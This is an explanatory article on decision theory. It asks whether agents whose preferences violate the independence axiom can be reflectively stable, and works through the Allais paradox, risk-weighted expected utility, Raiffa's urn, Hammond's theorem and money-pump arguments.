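# Can an agent whose preferences over lotteries violate independence be reflectively stable?

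## Lotteries, the independence axiom and reflective stability

Decision theory studies how an agent should choose when it is unsure what its choices will lead to. The standard theory is expected utility theory, which assigns each possible outcome a number called its utility. For each option, the agent averages the utilities of the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities, and it picks the option with the highest average. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) describes this as the prevailing theory of instrumental rationality, meaning the rationality of taking good means to whatever ends one has.

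Much of the case for expected utility theory goes back to the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern. In 1944 they showed that any agent whose preferences between gambles meet a few conditions ranks gambles exactly as if it were averaging utilities. Unlike most of these conditions, the independence axiom has many critics. Roughly, it requires that a preference between two gambles stay the same when both acquire the same chance of some third thing. The French economist Maurice Allais attacked the axiom in the early 1950s, and Fishburn (1988), in *Nonlinear Preference and Utility Theory*, credits his work with a growing awareness that people's reasoned judgements often go against expected utility.

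An agent is *reflectively stable* if it would keep its way of choosing even if it could rewrite itself. It is still disputed whether an agent that violates independence can be reflectively stable, even when it can compare any two lotteries and its preferences contain no cycles. Defenders of the axiom hold that such an agent will sometimes pay for things it could have had for free, and that it would change its way of choosing if it could. Critics hold that violating independence need not harm the agent.

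### Lotteries and mixtures

A lottery is a probability distribution over outcomes, such as a ticket with a 50% chance of paying $100, a 20% chance of paying $200 and a 30% chance of paying $300. An outcome includes every fact about the agent's situation that matters to the agent, but examples like this one mention only money for brevity.

Lotteries can themselves be prizes in other lotteries. For example, if a fair coin toss awards a certain $100 on heads and the ticket above on tails, the result is a *mixture* of the two. Its final probabilities are 0.75 for $100, 0.15 for $300 and 0.10 for $200. In general, the mixture "X with probability p, otherwise Y" gives each outcome p times its probability under X plus (1 − p) times its probability under Y.

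That arithmetic relies on an unstated assumption, which decision theorists call *reduction*, that the agent treats the coin toss followed by the ticket as a single lottery with the same final probabilities. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's notation builds this in by representing a two-stage gamble and its one-stage equivalent as the same object. The textbook chapter *Risk* lists reduction as a separate axiom, which is useful because an agent that cared about the order in which its uncertainty was resolved could reject reduction while accepting all the other axioms.

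### The axioms and the theorem

An agent's ordering of lotteries is *complete* if, for any lotteries X and Y, the agent finds X at least as good as Y, Y at least as good as X, or both. If both hold, the agent is indifferent between them. The ordering is *transitive* if, whenever the agent finds X at least as good as Y and Y at least as good as Z, it also finds X at least as good as Z. Here, *complete ordering* means an ordering with both properties, with ties allowed.

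*Continuity* requires that if lottery X is at least as good as Y, and Y is at least as good as Z, then there is some probability p at which the agent is indifferent between Y and "X with probability p, otherwise Z". For example, if an agent prefers 5 million to 1 million and 1 million to nothing, some chance of 5 million, with nothing otherwise, must be exactly as good as a certain 1 million. The axiom excludes agents for whom one thing is infinitely better than another. Fishburn regards the axiom as more "a concession to our system of real numbers" than a demand of reason.

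*Independence* is the condition that, for every X, Y and Z and every probability p above zero,

X is at least as good as Y exactly when "X with probability p, otherwise Z" is at least as good as "Y with probability p, otherwise Z".

Fishburn sets out the usual defence of independence using the two-stage picture, in which chance first settles whether the agent gets Z. Z has the same probability in both mixtures, and if it comes up, the agent is equally well off either way. The mixtures therefore differ only if Z does not come up, and then the comparison is between X and Y. Burghart, Epper and Fehr (2014), in *The Two Faces of Independence*, report a related defence that the economists Jacob Marschak and Paul Samuelson gave in the early 1950s. Goods in a shopping basket can complement each other, as coffee and sugar do, because the shopper consumes them together. But only one outcome of a lottery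 will happen, so, the argument goes, the value of one outcome should not depend on what the others are.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem applies to any agent whose ordering of lotteries is complete, transitive and continuous and satisfies independence. For any such agent, there is a utility function u that assigns a number to each outcome, such that the agent finds lottery X at least as good as lottery Y exactly when X's expected utility is at least as high as Y's. The function is unique except for the choice of zero and unit, which is also how the Celsius and Fahrenheit scales differ.

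A sketch of the proof shows where independence is needed. Let G be a good lottery and W a bad one. By continuity, any lottery L that falls between them is as good as some mixture that gives G with probability f and W otherwise. Independence guarantees that a higher chance of G is always better, so only one value of f will match. This value, f(L), is the score of L. Now suppose two such lotteries, K and L, are mixed half and half. By independence, replacing each with its equivalent mixture of G and W makes the whole neither better nor worse. The result gives G with probability ½f(K) + ½f(L), so the score of the mixture is the average of the two scores. The same argument works for any other proportions, and a score that behaves this way is an expected utility.

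Conversely, any agent that ranks lotteries by expected utility satisfies all four conditions. So if an agent has a complete and continuous ordering that violates independence, there is no utility function, however unusual, whose expectation the agent maximises.

### What is left without independence

An agent that violates independence can still have a continuous, complete ordering of lotteries. The essay *On The Independence Axiom* appeals to a theorem of the economist Gérard Debreu, which says that such an ordering has a numerical index V that gives better lotteries higher numbers. The agent can still compare any two options and pick a best one from any finite menu. However, the index of a half-and-half mixture no longer has to be the average of the indices of its parts, so V need not be linear in the probabilities.

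The continuity axiom above is strong enough when combined with independence, but too weak on its own. A comment under the post *concave utility question* gives a simple counterexample, an agent that finds all lotteries equally good except the certainty of one particular outcome, which it finds worse. This ordering satisfies the axiom as stated, but its index has to jump when the probability of the bad outcome reaches 1. Theorists who do without independence therefore tend to use a stronger version. Burghart and colleagues require that if each lottery in one converging sequence is at least as good as its counterpart in another, the limit of the first sequence is at least as good as the limit of the second.

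The difference is easy to draw when there are only three outcomes. Every lottery over a best, a middle and a worst outcome is a point in a triangle, and indifference curves connect the lotteries that the agent finds equally good. If the agent satisfies independence, these curves are straight and parallel. Burghart and colleagues prove that independence is equivalent to two conditions together, and that an agent can violate either one while satisfying the other. *Betweenness*, which makes the curves straight, holds when a mixture of two equally good lotteries is exactly as good as they are. *Homotheticity*, their name for the condition that makes the lines parallel, holds when mixing two lotteries with the worst outcome never changes which one the agent prefers.

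People seem to vary in whether and how they violate independence. In a laboratory experiment by Burghart and colleagues, participants chose three-outcome lotteries from menus with varying rates of exchange between probabilities. About a third chose consistently with independence. Another third violated independence but satisfied homotheticity, so they must have violated betweenness. The rest violated both independence and homotheticity.

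### The Allais pattern

Allais's example is still the standard case against the axiom. Take two separate choices.

In one choice, A is 1 million for sure, and B is an 89% chance of 1 million, a 10% chance of 5 million and a 1% chance of nothing. In the other, C is an 11% chance of 1 million and otherwise nothing, while D is a 10% chance of 5 million and otherwise nothing. Most people choose A over B, and most choose D over C.

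No utility function gives both preferences. Preferring A to B means

u(1 million) > 0.89 u(1 million) + 0.10 u(5 million) + 0.01 u(nothing),

and subtracting 0.89 u(1 million) from both sides leaves

0.11 u(1 million) > 0.10 u(5 million) + 0.01 u(nothing).

Preferring D to C means

0.10 u(5 million) + 0.90 u(nothing) > 0.11 u(1 million) + 0.89 u(nothing),

and subtracting 0.89 u(nothing) from both sides leaves

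0.10 u(5 million) + 0.01 u(nothing) > 0.11 u(1 million),

which is the opposite of what the first preference gave. It doesn't help to say that the agent values extra money less and less. Set the utility of nothing at 0 and of 1 million at 1. An expected utility maximiser then chooses A only if 5 million is worth less than 1.1, and chooses D only if 5 million is worth more than 1.1.

Rewriting the four lotteries as mixtures shows how Allais's preferences violate independence. Let S be 1 million for sure, and let R be a 10/11 chance of 5 million and otherwise nothing. Then A is "S with probability 11%, otherwise 1 million" and B is "R with probability 11%, otherwise 1 million". Replacing the fixed million with nothing gives C, "S with probability 11%, otherwise nothing", and D, "R with probability 11%, otherwise nothing". Both choices are therefore between an 11% chance of S and an 11% chance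 of R, with the same outcome filling the other 89%. Under independence, that outcome should not affect the choice, but people with Allais's preferences choose S when it is 1 million and R when it is nothing.

Writing this out as a sequence of events gives the *Allais tree*. The agent has an 89% chance of receiving the fixed prize, with no choice to make, and an 11% chance of then having to choose between S and R.

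### An ordering that fits the pattern

Risk-weighted expected utility makes one small change to the standard expected utility formula, which gives a complete ordering of lotteries that matches people's observed choices of A and D.

The blog post *Buchak on risk and rationality* (2014) shows how to rewrite expected utility so that the change is easy to see. List the possible utilities from worst to best, u₁, u₂, u₃ and so on. Start with the worst, which the agent is certain to get at least, and add each step up, multiplied by the probability of getting at least that far:

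EU = u₁ + P(at least u₂) × (u₂ − u₁) + P(at least u₃) × (u₃ − u₂) + …

This is ordinary expected utility with the terms rearranged. If nothing, 1 million and 5 million have utilities of 0, 1 and 2, then B's expected utility is 0 + 0.99 × 1 + 0.10 × 1 = 1.09, the same as 0.89 × 1 + 0.10 × 2.

Now pass each of those probabilities through a function r that rises from 0 to 1 as the probability does:

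REU = u₁ + r(P(at least u₂)) × (u₂ − u₁) + r(P(at least u₃)) × (u₃ − u₂) + …

If r(p) = p, the rule is the same as expected utility. If r(p) = p², a 50% chance of an improvement counts for only a quarter of the improvement, so the agent gives uncertain improvements less weight than their probabilities. With this r and the same three utilities, the Allais lotteries have the following values.

| Lottery | What it pays | Expected utility | Risk-weighted, r(p) = p² |
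|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 million for sure | 1 | 1 |
| B | 89% 1 million, 10% 5 million, 1% nothing | 1.09 | 0.9901 |
| C | 11% 1 million, 89% nothing | 0.11 | 0.0121 |
| D | 10% 5 million, 90% nothing | 0.20 | 0.02 |

The risk-weighted agent prefers A to B and D to C because the value it places on a percentage point of probability depends on the starting probability. When its chance of getting at least a million falls from 100% to 99%, it loses 1 − 0.9801 = 0.0199. When that chance falls from 11% to 10%, it loses 0.0121 − 0.01 = 0.0021. In both choices, the agent gives up one point of probability for a 10% chance of an extra 4 million, which is worth 0.01 to it. This gain is smaller than the first loss but larger than the second. With r(p) = p², the agent shows the Allais pattern whenever the utility of 5 million is between 1.21 and 2.99, so the result doesn't depend on a lucky choice of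 utilities.

The pattern also occurs with modest prizes. *Risk* has a version with two choices. The first is between a certain £1,000 and a gamble with an 80% chance of £1,000, a 19% chance of £1,200 and a 1% chance of nothing. The second is between a 20% chance of £1,000 and a 19% chance of £1,200. If the risk-weighted agent's utility equals the amount of money in pounds, it values the certain £1,000 at 1,000 and the gamble at about 987. In the second choice, it values the 20% chance at 40 and the 19% chance at about 43. The standard account of risk aversion in economics is that each extra pound is worth less than the one before. This agent values every pound the same, so its caution comes entirely from r.

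The economist John Quiggin introduced this kind of ordering in 1982, and the philosopher Lara Buchak places the theory in her 2013 book *Risk and Rationality* in the same tradition. Quiggin's successors often used such formulas to describe how people behave, while Buchak's addition was mostly a claim about rationality. She argues that expected utility theory leaves out a part of instrumental rationality, so agents who care about risk in this way are not making a mistake. On her view, two people can agree on how good and how likely each outcome is, and still reasonably differ on how much a chance of doing better should count against the prospect of doing badly.

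With r(p) = p², the index equals the expected utility of the worse of two independent draws from the lottery, as if the agent evaluated each gamble by imagining it played twice and keeping the worse result.

In the Allais tree, S alone is worth 1 to this agent and R alone is worth 2 × (10/11)², or about 1.65, so the agent prefers R. It still prefers R when the fixed prize is nothing, because mixing with nothing multiplies both values by 0.0121. Burghart and colleagues note that any other power of p would also multiply both values by the same factor, so mixing both lotteries with the worst outcome would never reverse a preference. The agent's preference reverses only when the fixed prize is the million.

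### Other families, and the taste for mixtures

Risk-weighted expected utility belongs to the *rank-dependent* family, in which the weight on an outcome depends on where it ranks among the others. Preferences in this family satisfy a restricted form of independence that applies only to lotteries under which the possible circumstances have the same order from worst to best. Menahem Yaari's dual theory and Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman's cumulative prospect theory are related theories.

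The *betweenness* family, which Eddie Dekel and Chew Soo Hong developed in the 1980s, keeps the straight contours but lets them fan out. Its simplest member is weighted utility, which gives each outcome a weight as well as a utility. A lottery's index is its average utility after each probability is multiplied by the outcome's weight and the results are rescaled to sum to 1. This can also produce the Allais pattern. If the utilities stay at 0, 1 and 2, "nothing" has a weight of 11 and each of the two prizes has a weight of 1, the four lotteries get 1, 0.991, 0.011 and 0.02.

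*Quadratic* utility, developed by Chew, Larry Epstein and Uzi Segal, gives each pair of outcomes a score and values a lottery by the average score of two independent draws from it. The risk-weighted agent with r(p) = p² also belongs to this family, because its score for a pair is the lower of the two utilities.

*Maximin* in its crudest form ranks a lottery by its worst possible outcome. This violates continuity as well as independence, because any chance of winning nothing, however small, makes a lottery as bad as winning nothing for certain. A milder version, which is continuous, ranks a lottery by its lowest expected utility across a set of utility functions.

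These orderings differ on whether an agent can strictly prefer a mixture to both of its parts, and later arguments depend on this difference. Under independence it can't. *Risk* discusses the clearest example of an agent who does, a mother invented by the economist Mark Machina. She has one treat and two children, Abbie and Ben, and she would rather toss a coin for it than give it outright to either. Suppose she likes giving it to Ben at least as much as giving it to Abbie. Mixing each option with an even chance of Ben getting the treat leaves the Ben option unchanged and turns the Abbie option into the coin toss. Independence then requires her to like giving the treat to Ben at least as much as the toss, but she prefers the toss.

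Orderings in the betweenness family can't accommodate her preference for the toss, because they always rank a mixture between its parts. Crude maximin can't either, but the milder maximin can. If one utility function counts only Abbie's getting the treat and another counts only Ben's, either gift has a lowest score of 0, while the toss has a lowest score of one half. Some quadratic orderings that score the pair "Abbie, Ben" above "Abbie, Abbie" and "Ben, Ben" also favour the toss.

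Agents with rank-dependent orderings can like or dislike mixing, depending on the shape of r. When r is concave, as with r(p) = √p, the agent can strictly prefer a mixture of two *risky* lotteries to both of them. It never prefers a mixture of two certain outcomes to the better one, so it can't reproduce the mother's preference. With r(p) = p², the agent dislikes mixing. It is indifferent between a certain million and a 70.7% chance of 5 million, valuing both at 1, but it values an even mixture of the two at only 0.85.

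Critics of independence disagree about which preferences to allow. After Scott Garrabrant, a mathematician who works on the theory of agents, came to reject independence, he explored weaker replacements in *concave utility question*. One of these axioms is that a mixture is never worse than the worse of its parts. Buchak's cautious agent violates it by assigning 0.85 to a mixture of two things each worth 1. A reply to the post contains a proof that, with finitely many outcomes, adding this axiom to completeness, transitivity and continuity yields an index on which, if two lotteries both meet some standard, any mixture of them does too. Garrabrant had hoped for the stronger result of a concave index, which could have been read as the lowest expected utility over some set of utility functions. He found a counterexample, and doubted that any simple axioms would guarantee concavity.

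### Coherence, loss and stability

People tend to confuse three questions about an agent whose preferences violate independence. The first is whether its preference ordering is coherent at a single moment, the second is whether someone could arrange offers so that it loses for sure, and the third is whether it would keep choosing as it does if it could change itself. These questions can have different answers.

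At any one moment, the risk-weighted agent's preferences are coherent in that they rank every pair of lotteries, contain no cycles, and never count a lottery as worse because a better outcome has become more likely. One can define "coherent" to include independence, but then coherence is no longer a reason to accept the axiom. The von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem doesn't supply a reason either. It separates orderings that fit the expected utility formula from those that don't, without showing that agents with the second kind suffer losses or can be exploited. The essay *there are no coherence theorems* makes this point. It reserves the phrase "coherence theorem" for a proof that any agent not representable as an expected utility maximiser is liable to pursue a strategy dominated by another available strategy. It denies that von Neumann and Morgenstern's result is such a proof, and is plainly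 right about that result, at least.

To show that the agent can lose for sure, one needs a sequence of offers and an account of how the agent responds to them. The standard *money pump* works on an agent that, among three goods, prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. Starting with C, the agent pays a penny to swap for B, another to swap for A and a third to swap back to C, so it has paid three pence for what it already had. The risk-weighted agent's preferences form a complete ordering, which contains no such cycle, so this pump does not work on it. Any pump that targets a violation of independence has to put a chance event between the offers, and its success then depends heavily on how the agent responds to learning the outcome of that event.

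Reflective stability also differs from immunity to sure loss. An agent might be safe from every sure loss and still regret its way of choosing, if that safety required worse plans. An agent might also be open to a sure loss only in a contrived situation it never expects to meet, and so have little reason to rebuild itself. Even expected utility maximisers get only qualified support on stability. One answer in the online discussion *why the focus on expected utility maximisers* defends them as a theoretical tool because such an agent is "maybe close to being stable under self-reflection and self-modification".

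Stability can also be asked of two things, the agent's ordering of lotteries and its *choice rule*, which is the procedure that turns the ordering into an act at a given point. The agent needs a choice rule because the ordering alone doesn't determine what it does. In the Allais tree with the million as fixed prize, the risk-weighted agent at the start values the plan "take S if I get to choose" (lottery A) at 1 and the plan "take R if I get to choose" (lottery B) at 0.9901. If the 11% chance comes up and the agent looks only at what can still happen, the same ordering values S at 1 and R at 1.65. Agents who share this ordering can still act differently, because their choice rules can differ. A *naive* agent re-decides at each point without foresight, so it plans to take S and then takes R. A *sophisticated* agent predicts that it will take R and allows for this in its earlier choices. A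 *resolute* agent carries out the plan that was best at the start and takes S.

A naive agent that foresaw how it would later choose might well make itself resolute. It would then have given up its choice rule but kept all its preferences over lotteries. Someone who claims that agents who violate independence are unstable may mean that they would abandon those preferences, or only that they would abandon the naive choice rule, which is a much weaker claim.

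The question in its present form comes from the same online discussion, which began with a doubt about whether expected utility maximisers are a good model of dangerous AI systems. Garrabrant replied in December 2022 that the whole concept of expected utility maximisation is a mistake, arguing that reflectively stable agents are *updateless*: they pick a policy, a complete rule for what to do after each possible observation, and do not disregard the possibilities that their observations rule out. Asked whether such an agent would still maximise expected utility, he answered that it need not. Each policy results in some lottery over outcomes, so an updateless agent can use any complete ordering of lotteries, whether or not it satisfies independence, and adopt the policy whose lottery ranks highest. In the Allais tree, the risk-weighted agent would adopt the policy of taking S, and the later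 comparison between S at 1 and R at 1.65 would not affect its choice. Garrabrant offered this only as a possibility, and said in the same reply that he did not think anyone yet had a coherent proposal.

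## The argument that consistent choice over time requires independence

The strongest case for independence concerns agents who choose in stages. Defenders of independence argue that preferring A to B and D to C causes a problem when some of the uncertainty resolves before the agent acts, even if it can look like harmless caution when the agent compares whole lotteries. An agent with these preferences will then either abandon its own plan or let a prize it can no longer win affect its choice.

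### Raiffa's urn

The decision theorist Howard Raiffa gave the classic version of this argument in 1968, and Lotito sets it out step by step in *Dynamic inconsistency in choice and different models of dynamic choice*. The example is the Allais tree with a time added to each step. An urn contains 89 orange balls and 11 white ones, and at 9:00 the agent draws one. If the ball is orange, the agent receives a prize Z. If it is white, the agent chooses at 9:05 between S, 1 million for sure, and R, a 10/11 chance of 5 million. At 8:55, before the draw, the agent has to announce which it will choose if the ball is white.

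Raiffa asks whether the choice at 9:05 would depend on what Z was, and whether the announcement at 8:55 would differ from the choice at 9:05. The natural answer to both is no. By 9:05 the agent has drawn a white ball and has no chance of getting Z. The announcement was already about what to do after drawing a white ball, so drawing one gives the agent no reason to change its mind.

But anyone who answers no to both questions has given up Allais's preferences. If Z is 1 million, the announcement is a choice between lotteries A and B. If Z is nothing, it is a choice between C and D. Suppose the agent makes the same choice at 9:05 in both cases and its announcement always matches that choice. Then it announces S both times, which gives A and C, or R both times, which gives B and D, so it can't end up with A and D, the pair that Allais's preferences favor.

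### The derivation

The same reasoning works for any three lotteries X, Y and Z. Suppose an agent faces a choice between X and Y with probability p > 0, and otherwise receives Z.

1. *Separability* means choosing at each point only by what can still happen from there. An agent that reaches the choice can no longer get Z, so it is willing to take X exactly when it finds X at least as good as Y, whatever Z was.
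2. *Dynamic consistency* means carrying out, at each later point, the plan that looked best at the start. So at the start the agent finds the plan "take X" at least as good as the plan "take Y" exactly when it would later be willing to take X.
3. By *reduction*, the agent treats the plan "take X" as the single lottery "X with probability p, otherwise Z", and it treats the plan "take Y" in the same way.

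It follows that the agent satisfies the independence axiom, meaning that it finds X at least as good as Y exactly when it finds "X with probability p, otherwise Z" at least as good as "Y with probability p, otherwise Z".

Defenders give a reason for each premise. An agent that violates separability lets its choice depend on events that could have happened but no longer can. An agent that violates dynamic consistency abandons its plan even though it has learned nothing that the plan did not allow for. Reduction follows from the ordinary rules of probability, and most authors on both sides want to keep it.

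Etchart-Vincent (2002), in *Adequate Moods for non-EU Decision Making in a Sequential Framework*, states that if an agent has a complete and continuous ordering and satisfies reduction and separability, then it is dynamically consistent if and only if it satisfies independence. An expected utility maximiser therefore never faces a conflict between its plans and its later choices. Since plans can't be observed directly, Etchart-Vincent explains that one could test for such a conflict by giving the agent the same problem twice, once with the choice after the chance event and once with a binding choice before it. A dynamically consistent agent chooses the same option both times.

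### Hammond's theorem

The derivation above begins with an agent that already has a preference ordering. The economist Peter Hammond showed that one can begin with much less. Hammond (1988), in *Consequentialist foundations for expected utility*, considers a rule that specifies which options are acceptable at every choice point of every finite decision tree. The rule may accept several options at once, but it never rejects them all. Grilo (2026), in *Consequentialist Foundations for Expected Utility*, gives Hammond's conditions in a plain-language summary, which a language model wrote and which Hammond reportedly called very good. The three main ones are these:

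- *Consequentialism*: if two trees make the same set of consequences achievable, acceptable behaviour leads to the same consequences in both, however different the shapes of the trees.
- *Consistency*: at any choice point, the rule recommends what it would recommend if the rest of the tree were a complete problem on its own.
- *Unrestricted domain*: the rule covers every finite tree that one can build from the given consequences.

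A rule meets all three conditions if and only if it maximises a complete ordering that satisfies both independence and a related condition for events with unknown probabilities. If the acceptable choices also vary continuously with the probabilities, the rule maximises expected utility.

Hammond's names for his conditions can mislead. His consistency condition corresponds to separability, because it requires the agent to treat what remains of a tree as a fresh problem. His consequentialism serves as both dynamic consistency and reduction, because it doesn't allow the agent to care whether it reaches a lottery in one step or several. The philosopher Edward McClennen, who rejects separability, reached a similar conclusion in *Consequentialist constructions*, a chapter of his 1990 book *Rationality and Dynamic Choice*. He argued that the way Hammond applies his principle commits him to a framework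 much like McClennen's own, whose four conditions include dynamic consistency and separability.

The proof of independence compares two decision trees. In the first, the agent has a probability p of reaching a choice between X and Y, and otherwise gets Z. In the second, it chooses immediately between "X with probability p, otherwise Z" and "Y with probability p, otherwise Z". Both trees offer the same final lotteries, so consequentialism requires the same result in both. Consistency requires the later choice in the first tree to match a simple choice between X and Y. The agent must therefore choose the mixture containing X over the one containing Y exactly when it would choose X over Y.

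Decision trees can also rule out cyclic preferences. Suppose an agent prefers X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X. If it chooses from all three, it must accept at least one, say X. Now split the choice, so that the agent either takes Y immediately or moves on to a choice between X and Z. If it moves on, it takes Z, so it never ends up with X, even though the same three lotteries are available. If it had accepted Y or Z from the full menu, a different split would have kept it from ending up with that lottery.

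Completeness follows almost trivially, since the rule always accepts something. As Grilo notes, an agent that found two options incomparable and picked one arbitrarily would look just like an indifferent one. This weakens the result as an argument for completeness, but it doesn't matter for agents that already have a complete ordering.

The theorem requires every probability in a tree to be above zero. If p were zero, both plans would give Z for certain, so consequentialism would allow either X or Y at the choice the agent never reaches. Consistency would then allow either in a simple choice between X and Y, and the agent would have to be indifferent between all options. In *Consequentialism, Non-Archimedean Probabilities, and Lexicographic Expected Utility*, Hammond concedes that his 1988 work could not treat zero-probability events satisfactorily, and he introduces probabilities that are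 infinitely small but not zero.

*Prerationality as Avoiding Predictably Regrettable Consequences* (Hammond 2022), the latest version of Hammond's argument, restates it in terms of regret. He borrows an example from the statistician Leonard Savage, in which a man buying a car for $2,134.56 is tempted to add a radio because the new total, $2,228.41, seems hardly different. Then he realises that if he already owned the car, he would never pay $93.85 for a radio. By regret, Hammond means regret at a mistake like this, which the man could have foreseen, rather than disappointment at bad luck. Hammond calls preferences *prerational* if an agent could use them to avoid all such mistakes in every finite tree, and he proves that prerational preferences must satisfy independence.

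### Paying to switch and paying to switch back

Hammond's theorem shows that an agent who violates independence must violate one of Hammond's conditions. We need a further argument to show that the agent loses something. The risk-weighted agent with r(p) = p² is a good test case.

In the Allais tree with a fixed prize of 1 million, this agent prefers the plan "take S" at the start (1 against 0.9901) but prefers R at the choice point (1.653 against 1).

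Now suppose a switch determines whether the agent gets S or R if the 11% chance comes up. The switch is at R, and a dealer offers to move it to S for a fee that lowers the agent's utility by 0.005 whatever the outcome. Accepting is worth 1 − 0.005 = 0.995, which is more than 0.9901, so a naive agent pays. There is an 89% chance that the switch then has no effect and the agent receives its million, less the fee. Otherwise, the agent reaches the choice point with the switch at S, and the dealer offers to move it back to R for the same fee. The move is worth 0.653 to the agent, so it pays again and is left with the gamble it started with, less two fees.

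The agent loses at least one fee whatever happens, and it could have avoided this by refusing both offers. The fees could also be larger, since the agent would pay up to 0.0099 for the first move of the switch and up to 0.653 for the second.

The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky uses the same device in *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*, with different gambles. Most people prefer a certain $1 million to a 90% chance of $5 million, but prefer a 45% chance of $5 million to a 50% chance of $1 million. The second pair is the first pair preceded by a coin toss that pays nothing on heads. Yudkowsky's switch starts at the certain million. Before the toss, the agent pays a penny to move it to the gamble. If the coin lands tails, the agent pays another penny to move it back.

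In Yudkowsky's version, where the fixed prize is nothing, the dealer can exploit some weighted-utility agents but not the risk-weighted agent. The risk-weighted agent values a 90% chance of 5 million at 1.62, so it prefers the gamble both before and after the toss. A weighted-utility agent that gives "nothing" a weight of 11 and each prize a weight of 1 changes its preference. Before the toss, it prefers the gamble, because it values a 45% chance of 5 million at 0.138 and a 50% chance of a million at 0.083. After the toss, it prefers the certain million, which it values at 1, to the gamble, which it values at 0.9. In the Allais tree with a million as the fixed prize, this weighted-utility agent prefers S to R both before and after the chance event, so it never pays to undo a switch, but the risk-weighted agent does.

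Lotito reports the economist Mark Machina's general version of this point. Any agent that prefers A to B and D to C will abandon its plan when the fixed prize is a million if it prefers R to S in a direct choice, and when the fixed prize is nothing if it prefers S to R. A dealer who knows the agent's preferences can therefore always pick a tree in which a naive agent loses.

Yudkowsky describes his demonstrations as intuitive arguments, not proofs. He thinks the real support comes from the statistician Abraham Wald's complete class theorem. He summarises results like this as showing that any rule for acting on observations either amounts to Bayesian updating from some prior or is strictly worse than a rule that does. But he also claims that an agent who can't be described as maximising expected utility always uses a *dominated* strategy, meaning one that another available strategy is sure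 to beat. His example doesn't establish this, because the agent in it considers only what can still happen once the toss is over, and doesn't foresee before the toss that it will do so. An agent that foresaw the second payment would refuse to make the first.

### Money pumps and Dutch books

A money pump is a known sequence of offers through which an agent pays for something it could have kept for free. A Dutch book is a set of bets, each acceptable to the agent, that together guarantee a loss. The difference affects which agents are exposed, but the popular argument that *On The Independence Axiom* sets out to reject treats the two as the same.

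Dutch books usually target an agent's probabilities. Yudkowsky imagines someone who gives a coin a 60% chance of landing heads and a 70% chance of landing tails. If this person pays 60 cents for a ticket worth $1 on heads and 70 cents for a ticket worth $1 on tails, they spend $1.30 to receive $1. The Allais pattern doesn't involve this error, since agents who show it can agree about the probabilities.

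The cautious risk-weighted agent is not vulnerable to Dutch books if its utility is linear in money. Because p² is never more than p, this agent never values a bet at more than its expected payoff. Every bet it accepts therefore has an expected payoff of zero or more, and so does any collection of such bets. A guaranteed loss would require a negative expected payoff, so no collection of bets it accepts can guarantee a loss. For example, the agent would pay only 25 cents for each of the two coin tickets, so buying both would earn it 50 cents.

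A more optimistic agent, with r(p) = √p, values each ticket at about 71 cents, so someone could sell it both for $1.41 if it judged each ticket separately. If it judged the two together, it would see a certain loss of 41 cents and refuse. So even for this agent, the Dutch book depends on the assumption that it values its bets one at a time.

The dealer with the switch could exploit the cautious agent because a chance event came between the offers.

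### Gustafsson's money pump for independence

Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, accepts that a money pump counts against an agent only if the agent knows the whole set-up in advance. It isn't necessarily irrational to lose money to someone who knows more than you. An agent that knows the set-up can use *backward induction*, which means predicting its later choices and taking them into account when making earlier ones. An agent that does this would refuse to pay to move the switch to S, because it could see that it would later pay to move the switch back.

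Gustafsson therefore uses a pump that works on agents with foresight, and credits the construction to Hammond, among others. Suppose the risk-weighted agent already holds lottery A, a certain million. The dealer offers to leave it alone for a fee of 0.005. If the agent refuses and the 11% chance then comes up, the dealer will offer to exchange S for R at no charge. The agent knows it would accept, because it values R alone at 1.653. Refusing to pay amounts to holding lottery B, worth 0.9901, while paying leaves it with 0.995. It therefore pays and ends up with a million less the fee, although it could have kept the full million by turning down both offers.

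The same construction works on any agent that prefers X to Y but prefers "Y with probability p, otherwise Z" to "X with probability p, otherwise Z". It relies on several assumptions:

- If an agent strictly prefers one lottery to another, it would give up some small amount to get the one it prefers.
- Separability holds, so the agent's choice between S and R depends only on S and R.
- The agent uses backward induction, at least at points that it can reach without having already chosen irrationally.
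- A rational agent that knows the set-up never pays for something it could have kept by walking away from every offer.
- The set-up is possible, and preferences that would force an otherwise rational agent into such a loss in some possible situation are irrational.

The qualification about backward induction answers the common worry that some money pumps require the agent to trust its own future rationality even after it has done something irrational, with no clear reason why it should. *Money-Pump Arguments* avoids this problem by using pumps in which the agent has no further choices to make once it follows backward induction and pays the fee.

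The last assumption matters more than it may seem to. The agent may never meet a dealer like this, and paying the fee is sensible given its preferences. Gustafsson agrees that the payment is reasonable, but he thinks that a loss in a merely possible situation is enough to show that the preferences behind it are irrational. Someone who only wants to know whether the agent would rewrite itself will also care how likely such situations are.

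An agent with foresight can respond to Raiffa by giving up dynamic consistency, so that it never adopts a plan it would later abandon, even if that plan was the best one. The derivation shows only that the agent has to give something up, whereas Gustafsson's pump shows that it can lose money as a result.

### Which violations a pump can exploit

The Allais pattern alone doesn't determine whether the agent prefers S or R in a direct choice, and the pump above depends on that preference. Gustafsson therefore adapts an argument of Raiffa's into another pump, which requires only the Allais pattern.

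A fair coin toss gives the agent lottery C on heads and lottery B on tails. After the toss, the dealer will offer to replace C with D, or B with A, and will charge two small fees for either exchange. An agent with Allais's preferences will accept whichever offer it gets. But an even chance of C or B has the same final probabilities as an even chance of D or A: 50% for 1 million, 5% for 5 million and 45% for nothing. Before the toss, the agent therefore expects the exchanges to leave its overall lottery unchanged, less two fees. If the dealer offers at that point to cancel the exchanges for a single fee, the agent accepts. In every case it ends up one fee worse off than if it had refused all the offers. A fee of 0.003 would be small enough for the risk-weighted agent, which values D 0.0079 more than C and A 0.0099 more than B.

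This pump needs the further assumption that a lottery gets worse if each of its outcomes gets slightly worse and the probabilities stay the same. As Gustafsson points out, Buchak accepts a stronger principle, so she can't escape the pump by rejecting this assumption.

Other violations of independence require more assumptions, as Gustafsson shows.

| The agent's preferences | What the pump needs in addition to the assumptions above |
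|---|---|
| Prefers X to Y, but prefers the mixture with Y to the mixture with X | Nothing |
| Shows the Allais pattern, with no known preference between S and R | A lottery gets worse if all its outcomes get slightly worse |
| Prefers X to Y, but is indifferent between the mixtures | A complete ordering; a lottery gets worse if a part of it that has some chance of occurring gets worse |
| Is indifferent between X and Y, but not between the mixtures | The same as in the row above; paying a fee for nothing is always worse than not paying it |

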